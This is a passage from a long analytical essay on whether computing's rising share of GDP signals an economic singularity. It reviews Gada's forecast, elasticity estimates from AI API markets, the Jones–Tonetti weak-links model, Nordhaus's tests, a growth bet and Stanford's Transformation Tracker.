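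These estimates are crude because they attribute every change in the share to the price. But all are below the 1.13 required for Gada's slowest case, and those for the period since 2000 don't produce a crossing date.

Jones and Tonetti's model also helps explain why the share didn't fall much further. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between production tasks. When computers are a small part of costs, the price elasticity of demand for computers doing a fixed set of tasks is about the same. If computers had kept doing the same tasks while their prices fell by 37 percent a year, their share would have dropped from 4.3 percent in 2000 to well under a hundredth of a percent by 2023. In models of this kind, the share of income that goes to machines falls as machines improve and rises as they take on more tasks. On this reading, new tasks offset most of the effect of falling prices.

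### Lighting

Artificial light went through a similar fall in price much earlier, with its real price dropping by a factor of a thousand over two centuries. In 1800, a middle-class urban American household spent perhaps 4 percent of its income on candles, lamps, oil and matches. Two centuries later, such a household used more than a hundred times as much light and spent less than 1 percent of its income on it. These figures come from a 1997 study by Nordhaus, which was summarised in a 2001 essay on the economist Brad DeLong's website. A reader quoted that summary in a 2004 discussion on Econlib, an economics site.

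By the formula above, with a thousandfold fall in price in place of the 1.59, that implies an elasticity of about 0.8 or less. People gained a great deal from cheap light, and Nordhaus credited it with 7 percent of the growth in real wages over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But someone who had extrapolated lighting's share of spending from its technical progress would have predicted a rise, when the share actually fell.

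Computing has held its share much better than lighting did. Computing gets a thousand times cheaper every fifteen years at Gada's rate. With an elasticity of 0.8, its share would have fallen to a quarter of its initial level in that time, but the income share in Jones and Tonetti's chart fell by less than a third in more than twenty years.

One explanation is that people need only so much light in a room but keep finding new uses for computers. In the Econlib discussion, the blogger Mark Bahner argued that computers differ from lighting, textiles and steel because they think. If he is right, computing can draw on the money that employers now pay in wages, which is far more than people ever spent on candles. Another participant had already argued that running office software twice as fast doesn't let a business halve its workforce. Both can be true, since Bahner's argument is about new work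 for computers and the other is about work they already do.

### New uses

The case for an elasticity above one therefore depends on new uses. A commenter on Quiggin's site couldn't believe the figure would turn out below one, because it is easy to imagine computers improving almost anything people do. In his view, new uses spread slowly because everything else takes time. The chips for digital mobile phones existed well before the phones were common, but companies still had to build factories and networks, and customers had to get used to the product. Digital cameras had little advantage over film until people also had computers, cheap storage and email.

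If this is right, the response to a price cut is spread over many years, so short-run estimates are too low. The commenter's examples also show why the response may not last. Another reader pointed out that digital cameras had wiped out film and that the industry was already laying off the cameras' designers. A new use adds to spending once, but then its price falls like any other, and spending on it shrinks unless people keep wanting more of it.

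So computing's share of GDP rises only if new uses add spending faster than falling prices shrink the share spent on existing uses. If the elasticity for existing uses is 0.8, as for lighting, their share of GDP shrinks by about 9 percent a year under Gada's price trend. For computing's total share to keep growing by 5.2 percent a year, new uses would have to add spending equal to 14 percent of existing computing spending each year. This would have to continue for seventy years, as computing's share rose from 1.5 to 50 percent of GDP.

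A reader on Crooked Timber, the group blog where Quiggin's post also appeared, argued that the elasticity must exceed one, since computers had spread from a couple of government machines in the 1940s to everyone's phone and car. That history shows that new uses arrived quickly, but it can't separate the effect of price from that of invention, because some uses, such as spreadsheet software, didn't exist in 1945.

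### Estimates for AI services

AI services are the most obvious new use. Since 2025, researchers have had good data on them from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' AI models. Sellers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that sell access to the same open-source model at different prices, so differences in model quality can't distort the result. It estimates elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on what else it controls for.

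The second figure happens to match the one implied by Gada's forecast, but it measures the response to a price cut by a single seller. Many of that seller's new customers come from other sellers of the same model, so total spending on AI need not rise. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, and conclude that in the short run cheaper AI probably doesn't increase total spending. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1.5. At the top of that range the singularity would arrive within forty years, while at the bottom computing's share would fall towards zero.

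*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, shows how easily an estimate of elasticity can cross 1. Lisk grouped the models into 20 products by company and tier, followed them for 27 weeks, and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78. This estimate assumes that the whole market, including customers who buy elsewhere, is twice the usage he could observe. When he assumed it was one and a half times the observed usage, the elasticity became 1.10.

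Both of Lisk's figures describe a price cut on one product while other prices stay the same. In his preferred model, if every price fell by 1 percent, total use would rise by only about 0.1 percent. This is too low for a long-run forecast because he treats the size of the market in any given week as fixed. In the same six months, weekly use of the models he tracked tripled, although their posted prices barely changed.

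Growth like that is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the price of AI should be measured per token or per unit of capability. Demirer and colleagues find that a model as capable as GPT-4 became about a thousand times cheaper in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept switching to better models. If the price is measured per token, use soared for reasons other than price, but if it is measured per unit of capability, the price collapsed and customers spent the savings on more capability, as they would if the elasticity were one or more.

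Price cuts in the summer of 2026 provided something closer to an experiment. OpenAI offered two of its new models, Luna and Terra, at half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. Three days into the offer, it also cut their list prices by about 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), bringing the combined discounts to 90 and 60 percent. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. If the full discounts had applied throughout, spending would have risen by about 40 percent on Luna and more than doubled on Terra, implying elasticities of 1.1 and 1.9.

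The discounts clearly caused most of the jump. Sol, a third model launched on the same day, stayed at full price, and its use rose by only about a tenth. Use of the two discounted models rose 13.8-fold, but their share of the tokens on OpenRouter went from 0.7 percent to 7.8 percent, so the total grew by a third at most. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. The figures can't show how much of the new use would otherwise have gone to a rival.

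Customers' behavior after the half-price offer ended supports the idea of a slow response. Both prices doubled, yet over the next six days customers used on average 38 percent more of the two models than during the offer. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, but those who stayed were much larger buyers. A company that has built a product around a cheap model is unlikely to stop using it the week the price goes up. Building the product may also take a year, so a price cut's full effect on spending could take far longer to appear than the few weeks or months these studies cover.

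## Why should half of the economy be the threshold?

Gada explains his choice of 50 percent in one sentence of *Timing the Singularity*. He writes that once computing products make up half of the world economy, the other half would very quickly shrink to a tiny percentage, particularly if human-surpassing artificial intelligence occupied "that 50%". The phrase could refer to the computing half, in which case AI is displacing the rest of the economy, or to the other half, in which case AI is turning activities that had little to do with computers into computing.

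Part of the reason is arithmetic. If computing's share of GDP keeps growing by 7 percent a year after it reaches half, the rest of the economy's share will fall to 30 percent after five years, 8 percent after nine, and zero after about ten.

But the same arithmetic works for other thresholds. The rest of the economy would shrink to nothing in under 14 years if computing's share started at 40 percent, and in under eight if it started at 60 percent. The quick decline also depends on the share's growth rate staying fixed to the end, which doesn't happen on the S-curve described earlier.

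Gada also assumes that such a takeover would amount to a singularity, but people could spend nearly all their money on computing while technology changed at a pace they found easy to follow. His argument needs a reason why change would speed up as computing's share rises. He doesn't give one, but growth accounting, which splits an economy's growth into contributions from its parts, provides a possible one.

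### Growth as a weighted average

An economy's real growth is approximately the average of its sectors' real growth, weighted by their shares of GDP. With s for computing's share,

total growth = s × growth of computing + (1 − s) × growth of the rest

Gada estimates that the amount of computing people buy grows by 78 percent a year. If everything else grows by 2 percent, the whole economy grows by 2.8 percent when computing's share of GDP is 1 percent, by 9.6 percent when the share is 10 percent, and by 40 percent when the share is 50 percent. At 40 percent growth, the economy doubles about every two years. Total growth passes 30 percent a year when computing's share reaches 37 percent, which happens in 2056 in Gada's middle case.

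This is the best argument for a threshold somewhere near half. It explains how a smoothly rising share could produce a dramatic change without the rest of the economy disappearing first. The simple sum values both years' output at the first year's prices. American statisticians average that result with one based on the second year's prices, when computing is much cheaper. Their method raises the share needed for 30 percent growth to a little over 40 percent, which is even closer to Gada's figure.

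The 78 percent annual growth rate is the weak point. At Gada's starting share of 1.5 percent, it implies that computing was already adding about 1.2 percentage points a year to world growth. The US Commerce Department estimated that IT added about the same amount to US growth in 1998. But IT was then about 8 percent of the US economy, so its real output had to grow by only about 15 percent to add that much. Growth of 78 percent would have added more than six points.

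Later figures are lower. The US digital economy grew by 9.9 percent a year in real terms from 1997 to 2017, which at its 2017 share of GDP would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual GDP growth. A narrower definition doesn't support Gada's number either. Computers, chips, software publishing and data hosting made up 2.6 percent of US GDP in 2023. If their output had been growing by 78 percent a year, they would have added two percentage points to annual GDP growth, as much as the average annual growth in US income per person since 1870.

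The gap exists partly because Gada applies the improvement in chips to everything in his basket. A payroll program doesn't get 59 percent better each year just because its chip does, and statisticians try to measure how much the program itself improves. The table shows how much the threshold depends on this choice, assuming the rest of the economy still grows by 2 percent.

| Real growth of computing output | Total growth when computing is half of GDP | Share at which total growth reaches 30% |
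|---|---|---|
| 78% a year | 40% | 37% |
| 50% a year | 26% | 58% |
| 30% a year | 16% | 100% |
| 15% a year | 8.5% | Never |
| 10% a year | 6% | Never |

At the rates measured for broad groups of IT industries, even an economy that consisted entirely of computing wouldn't grow by 30 percent a year.

The 78 percent case also implies steep deflation. Gada assumes in his table that nominal world GDP keeps growing by 6 or 7 percent a year. If real GDP grew by 40 percent at the same time, average prices would have to fall by about 24 percent a year. He doesn't allow for this in the 2009 calculation.

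### Baumol's cost disease

The weighted average takes computing's share as given, but the share changes as prices fall. The economist William Baumol described the problem in the 1960s with the example of live music. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep attending them, a growing share of spending goes to the activity whose productivity hasn't improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

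Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve", no matter how good machines become at everything else.

Gada expects the slowly improving half of the economy to shrink as a share of GDP, whereas Baumol's reasoning implies that the fast-improving half will. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards whatever has become relatively cheaper. Suppose computing has reached half of GDP and its prices fall by Gada's 37 percent a year relative to everything else. After ten years, computing's share rises to two-thirds if the elasticity is 1.15. If the elasticity is 0.3, the share falls to less than 4 percent, and total growth sinks back towards the growth rate of the rest of the economy.

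Computers' share of US business income has fallen since 2000, which fits the second case better than the first. But computers could do only some kinds of work during that period, and Gada's argument is about machines that surpass people.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti have built a growth model around this problem. In their model, output requires many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortfall in another. Jones illustrates the lagging tasks, or weak links, with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts.

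The model gives a direct answer to what happens when machines master half of the economy. Suppose they become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is less than 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. The table gives the multiple for several shares and elasticities.

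| Share of GDP that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and report a gain of 18 percent. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's 2026 journal article in which AI replaces half of all inputs and raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure for an elasticity of 0.2. A one-time gain of that size, spread over ten years, would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth.

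In this model, the half of the economy that machines had perfected would then disappear from GDP, because its products would cost nothing. Computing's share would fall from 50 percent to zero, and a forecaster watching the share would conclude that the singularity was no longer coming.

If σ is 1 or more, by contrast, infinite productivity at even a single task makes output infinite, so a threshold of 2 percent of the economy would work as well as 50 percent. Half therefore isn't a natural boundary under either assumption.

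In their history of automation, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33 percent of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950, 55 percent in 1975 and 81 percent in 2023. The share passed half about fifty years ago, and growth did not take off. Capital's share of income was about a third in 1950, 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. The task estimates are shaky because they come from asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when machines took them over, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They also cover every kind of machine, from combine harvesters to servers.

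### When the last tasks go

Those calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. They run the simulation with two sets of assumptions, which they regard as extremes.

In the slow version, machines keep improving as they have across the private business sector. Growth in US income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be without the acceleration.

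In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches 6.1 percent by 2030 and 9.6 percent by 2040 (7.3 and 13 percent in Jones's May 2026 slides), and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. That date is close to Gada's 2060 by coincidence, because the calculation does not use computing's share of GDP.

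Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If machines never learn to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the pace at which the model assumes people improve, but it explodes if machines learn to do them all. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A threshold based on this model would be close to 100 percent and would apply to tasks instead of spending.

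AI optimists mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), this disagreement is the main reason AI company heads expect large effects within decades or even years, while economists publish models in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040.

The most direct reply is Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general labour around the end of this decade, whereas the slow version of Jones's model implies the 2040s or later. Once people no longer do the tasks that hold production back, the low elasticity of substitution between tasks matters little. Bayesian Investor therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

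This forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, for which the evidence is much weaker. The author also accepts that energy and other limits would remain. But the disagreement is useful because it depends on whether general-purpose robots arrive, which people can observe within a few years.

Speed may matter in another way. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. But none of these replies supports a threshold of half, because they concern how soon or how fast machines will take over nearly all the tasks that growth requires.

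### Farming and cheap AI

Farming once made up most of economic output, as computing would in Gada's forecast, but explosive growth did not follow. Davidson cites estimates that world output growth did not reach 0.3 percent a year until about 1400. At that rate, an economy takes more than two centuries to double.

Gada could fairly reply that farming improved slowly and his products improve fast, since the weighted average multiplies a sector's share by its growth. But farming later sped up, and its share shrank. One combine harvester now replaces dozens of workers who threshed by hand, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 farm machinery has improved at least 3.2 percentage points a year faster than farm workers have. People can eat only so much, so as food got cheaper they had more money to spend on other things. Gada's threshold requires a sector to be very large while it is improving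 very fast, and farming has never been both.

Explosive change might also arrive while computing's share of GDP is still small. Suppose AI took over all the cognitive work that Jones and Tonetti value at a third of GDP, and did it at a twentieth of the present cost. That work would then cost less than 2 percent of today's GDP. Computing's share could therefore stay far below 50 percent during one of the largest changes in the history of work.

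AI might not be that cheap, however. If chips were scarce, or if a few companies controlled the best systems, sellers could charge nearly as much as the workers had earned, and AI might take most of that third. The computing share would then reflect the sellers' market power as well as the capability of their machines. Higher memory prices had a similar effect on chip sales in 2026.

AI could also speed up growth outside computing. The weighted average used a growth rate of 2 percent a year for everything else. If AI systems invented crops, drugs and building methods that raised that rate to 30 percent, the world economy would grow by about 30 percent a year even if computing were only 1 percent of GDP.

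Some of the benefits might never enter GDP. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life, and suggests that such gains might matter more than faster growth.

### Thresholds on growth itself

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by setting the threshold on growth in world GDP instead of computing's share of it. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the economy doubles every 2.6 years. That growth rate is about ten times the present one, and growth has risen tenfold before. In the estimates he uses, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

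Davidson attributes the past acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. AI systems that could replace workers and researchers might restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson finds explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He takes seriously the objection that a few tasks machines can't do would hold back growth, and notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2 percent a year for 150 years.

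His definition needs no list of computing products, and it would count explosive growth from any cause. But it gives little indication of how close the world is to the threshold. A computing share of 5 percent is a tenth of the way to Gada's threshold of 50 percent, whereas growth of 3 percent a year is compatible with an explosion in ten years or never.

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet on a threshold of this kind against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The bet is about whether US growth will take off by the end of 2033. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded in any quarter up to a year earlier.

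The reference to the peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output fell by 15 percent and then returned to its old level within a year, it would have grown by almost 18 percent, but that growth wouldn't count toward the bet. The terms also specify that GDP is divided by the number of humans, even if official population statistics someday include AI systems.

MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side, so the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Each side expects to profit, so they don't share that estimate. MacAskill's side may believe the chance is well above 20 percent, because its winnings would be worth less to it in a world where everyone is getting rich. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

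The bet requires growth of 15 percent, half of Davidson's rate, in one country within seven and a half years. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fast version, growth would be below that in 2033, with either the original figures or Jones's later ones. In Gada's middle case, computing reaches 7.6 percent of world GDP that year, and the weighted average gives total growth of only 7.8 percent. For total growth to reach 15 percent, computing's share would have to be about 17 percent, even with its output growing by 78 percent a year.

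## What do economists' tests for a singularity show?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus also extrapolates rising shares to a threshold, but he takes the threshold from a growth model and checks whether other figures are moving as the model requires. He defines the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, which would double the economy in under four years. Davidson's explosive growth starts at 30 percent. Nordhaus circulated the paper in 2015 and revised it in 2017, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final version in 2021. In the 2017 version, he concludes that the singularity "is not near" and is probably a century or more away.

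### Growth through demand

People need physical goods such as food, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. In Nordhaus's account, faster computing therefore speeds up the whole economy only if information can easily replace other things. This can happen if consumers spend more of their money on information, or if producers use more of it to make everything else.

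His example of the first case is an economy that makes only information and handicrafts. Workers and machines form a single input that can make either. Productivity grows quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts, so information gets relatively cheaper, and the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at the rate

growth of the ratio = (σ − 1) × (productivity growth in information − productivity growth in handicrafts)

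where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is 1.25 and the gap in productivity growth is 10 percentage points, the ratio grows by 2.5 percent a year. Nordhaus applies this to computers, which made up about 2.0 percent of consumption in 2000. The formula gives about 2.6 percent a decade later, and he reports that this is almost exactly what happened. At the same rate, computers would reach half of consumption in about 2155.

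In this model, growth speeds up as spending moves towards information, but only to a limit, so demand alone can't produce a singularity. Total growth is an average of the two sectors' growth rates. If productivity grows by 10 percent a year in one sector and not at all in the other, total growth can't pass 10 percent.

Nordhaus compared price changes with spending shares across categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories with falling relative prices tended to lose share, the opposite of the shift a singularity would require, and this lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The results for information technology were mixed. From 1990 to 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by 21 percent a year and its share rose, while video equipment got 11 percent cheaper a year and lost share.

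### Growth through production

Nordhaus's second model has one product and two inputs, labour and information capital. Households save a fixed fraction of output, and firms invest it in more information capital, which also improves in quality every year. If α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, then

growth of output = α × (growth in the quality of capital + growth in its quantity) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

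What happens next depends on σ, which here measures how easily capital can replace labour.

If σ is 1, α never changes and growth settles at a constant rate. With α at 30 percent, quality improving by 10 percent a year and no growth in the workforce, output grows by 4.3 percent a year indefinitely. If σ is below 1, better capital makes labour the bottleneck. Capital's share shrinks towards zero and, however fast computers improve, output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce, so income per person stops rising.

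If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent and labour no longer limits output. Output then depends almost entirely on information capital, and part of that output becomes new information capital. Because each unit of capital also produces more every year, the same saving rate produces ever faster growth, and nothing in the model limits the growth rate. In the demand version, by contrast, the input used to produce information grows at its own fixed rate.

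Nordhaus simulated this with a constant workforce, quality growth of 10 percent a year and σ of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth is too high to fit on his chart. It passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent, which is where his threshold comes from. The formula gives the same result if the quantity of capital is growing by 15 percent a year at that point, since 0.8 × (10 + 15) is 20. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are growing by 200 percent a year.

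Growth can't become infinite, but Nordhaus doubts that an energy shortage would stop it early. He calculates that the energy needed for one computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

The date is very sensitive to σ. In this model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's compounds, as a ratio also does in the S-curve version of Gada's forecast. If quality-adjusted capital per worker grows by 15 percent a year, capital's share takes 141 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent when σ is 1.1, 64 years when it is 1.25, and 38 years when it is 1.5.

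### The tests

Under the production model, six things must be true of an economy approaching a singularity. Nordhaus checked them against US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Indicator | What the model requires | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutability of capital and labour | σ above 1 | About 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Slower than in the 1950s | Fails |
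| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passes, about 2100 |
| Capital-output ratio | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly | Fails |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Up slowly since 1960 | Passes, over 100 years |
| Unmeasured productivity growth | Productivity speeding up outside the IT industries | No general increase | Fails |

The test of substitutability is the most important in theory but the least conclusive. Nordhaus's estimate of σ for US business from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08, but it drops to 0.66 when he allows for a steady trend in technology that favours one input over the other. Easy substitution and a trend in technology could each explain the movement in capital's share, and the data can't easily separate them. The estimates he reviews from other economists run from about 0.7 to 1.25. In the simulation, growth explodes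 within a lifetime at the top of that range but never does at the bottom.

His figures for information capital alone are higher. For information-processing equipment, such as computers and communication gear, he gets 1.57 over 1929-2015 but 0.71 since 2000. For software, he gets 1.25 since 2000.

Nordhaus's productivity test uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. This growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. He considers this a weak test for a singularity because many other things could also raise productivity growth.

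Capital's share of income does pass the test. It has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by almost 0.5 since 2000. Nordhaus extends the faster trend in a straight line and reaches 80 percent in 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the sample. That margin is too narrow, because his line implies a share of about 40 percent in 2015, which would take 200 years to reach 80 percent at the slower rate since 1990. If the share instead grew by a fixed percentage each year, as the share in Gada's projection does, it would reach 80 percent in 2074. The model implies neither curve, because in it the ratio of capital's income to labour's compounds. Projecting that ratio gives 2106, so the straight line is a fair approximation.

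Whether information technology contributed to the rise at all is less clear. Nordhaus notes that capital income includes rent from housing and some of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement error.

The ratio of quality-adjusted capital to economic output fell by 0.5 percent a year from 1960 to 1990 and by 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2012. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, but the gap narrowed over time from 6.4 to 3.9 percent a year.

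The last test deals with the objection that statistics miss the benefits of new technology. Nordhaus quotes Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who argued in 2015 that productivity was booming in ways nobody could measure. Businesses buy about three-quarters of IT products. If statisticians underestimated how much those products had improved, the businesses that use them, such as airlines and steelmakers, would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would grow faster. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries between 1987 and 2014. Productivity grew unusually fast in computers and electronics, at almost 8 percent a year, but even there growth slowed sharply after 2000.

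Productivity figures could still miss growth in some consumer products, which Nordhaus puts at about 2.5 percent of GDP. Missing 10 percentage points of productivity growth a year in these products would lower the overall figure by 0.25 points (10 percent of 2.5 percent), not the 0.025 points he gives. An error of that size would equal a quarter of measured productivity growth since 2000, but it wouldn't reverse the result, because leaving out the same amount every year doesn't conceal an acceleration.

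In the first version of the paper, from 2015, Nordhaus also tested whether the price of capital goods was falling faster relative to wages and whether wage growth was accelerating. Capital goods prices fell by 1.4 percent a year relative to wages from 1960 to 1990 but by only 0.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2012, and wage growth slowed too. He later dropped both tests and added those for substitutability and unmeasured productivity.

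### The information capital share

In the test closest to Gada's method, Nordhaus measures information capital as a percentage of all the country's private fixed assets, which include offices, factories, machines and houses, valued at what it would cost to replace them today. His two main categories of information capital are information-processing equipment and intellectual property products, a group that covers software, research and development (R&D), and works such as films.

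| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Intellectual property products | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| of which R&D | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Both categories together | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Nordhaus projected the share at its 1960-2012 growth rate and reported only that it would not reach 80 percent within a century. He doesn't say which rows he added up, so the next table repeats the calculation for several combinations of rows, counting from 2012. The figures for computers and software are rough because the shares are small and rounded.

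| What counts as information capital | Period used for growth | Yearly share growth | Date for 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories | 1960–2012 | 1.5% | 2148 |
| Both categories | 1990–2012 | 0.5% | 2448 |
| Computers and software | 1990–2012 | 1.9% | 2209 |
| Information-processing equipment | 1990–2012 | −0.9% | None |

The growth rate accounts for the whole gap between these dates and Gada's 2060. Nordhaus starts from a much larger share, which should bring the date forward. If information capital's share grew from 10.1 percent at Gada's rate of 7 percent a year, it would pass 80 percent in 2042. Gada's starting share and threshold with Nordhaus's 1.5 percent growth would give 2240. The higher threshold matters much less, since lowering it from 80 to 50 percent moves the 2148 date only to 2117.

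Nordhaus's rate is lower than Gada's partly because Nordhaus measured his over half a century, while Gada took his from the chip industry. Falling prices also lower Nordhaus's rate, because servers valued at replacement cost lose value whenever new ones get cheaper. From 1990 to 2012, the quantity of information-processing equipment grew by 4 to 6 percent a year relative to output, but its share of the value of all capital fell.

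But this share, too, covers more than computing. More than a third of it is R&D, which includes the search for new drugs. Computers and software together made up only 2.1 percent of capital in 2012. The denominator includes houses, so a rise in building costs lowers the share even if firms buy as many computers as before.

The 80 percent threshold is also badly matched to this test. In a simulation where all capital is information capital, Nordhaus found that growth took off when capital received 80 percent of income. He then applied the same number to information's share of capital. But the simulation includes no other kind of capital, so it can't show how large information's share must be for growth to take off.

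Computers' share of the capital stock is also much harder to raise than their share of spending, because they wear out or become obsolete quickly. Suppose computers last 5 years and buildings last 50. If firms spent equal amounts on each every year, their buildings would end up worth about ten times as much as their computers, and computers would be only 9 percent of the stock. To raise that to 80 percent, firms would have to devote about 98 percent of their investment to computers. Growth could surely change a great deal before computers reached that share.

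The data were already old when the article appeared. The files deposited with it, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), include a capital-stock workbook from June 2014. Nordhaus probably used no data from after 2012 in this test, so it covers none of the recent AI boom.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a version of these tests every month. It launched the Takeoff Tracker on 10 June 2026, and its launch announcement described the tracker as "in the spirit of" Nordhaus's research (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). By the 1 July update, the lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

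The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the information capital share. It dropped substitutability because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also dropped unmeasured productivity because nobody regularly publishes a figure for it, although the lab hopes to add one from its own research.

The lab dropped the capital-output ratio, arguing that it could rise or fall. Firms may pile up equipment before it raises output much, but once machines drive growth, each unit of capital should produce more and the ratio should fall. Nordhaus's own equations partly support this. In the last stage of his model, output per unit of capital rises every year. The ratio rises only if capital is adjusted for quality, and even then it levels off as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. Failing this test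 is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than Nordhaus suggests.

The lab added total output growth, output per hour worked, energy use, electricity generation and real interest rates. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they then have less reason to save. Two further indicators measure how much of a dollar spent on a product ends up with owners of capital instead of workers, when the money is traced back through all the product's suppliers. If that share were 100 percent, machines could make more machines without any paid labour.

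Nordhaus's information capital share became three separate indicators in the tracker. They leave out houses, which fixes one of the problems with his version.

To classify an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for good or bad years to carry over into the next. It then simulates thousands of possible paths after 2019 with the trend held flat at its 2010 level. If the latest one-year average is above the 95th percentile of the simulated values, the lab calls it strong evidence of transformation. An average between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence, one at or below the 20th is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

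| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; output per hour; both supply-chain indicators; energy consumption |
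| Contradictory evidence | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports no decisive evidence of transformation. Real interest rates, which the lab rated neutral at the launch in June, were the only indicator that had changed category by July.

The label "strong evidence" is misleading for the two indicators that received it. The lab says both have continued their historical upward trends. They qualify because the rule compares them with a flat line from 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually qualify too. The lab chose this rule on purpose, to count the persistence of a trend as evidence. But when Nordhaus extended the same kind of trend in capital's share, he got a date around 2100, so the indicators would give the same reading even if a singularity were a lifetime away.

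Some indicators would also pass by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, about one in five, or two or three of the twelve, should lie above the 80th percentile. Six passed, but several of them measure nearly the same thing and would tend to rise together.

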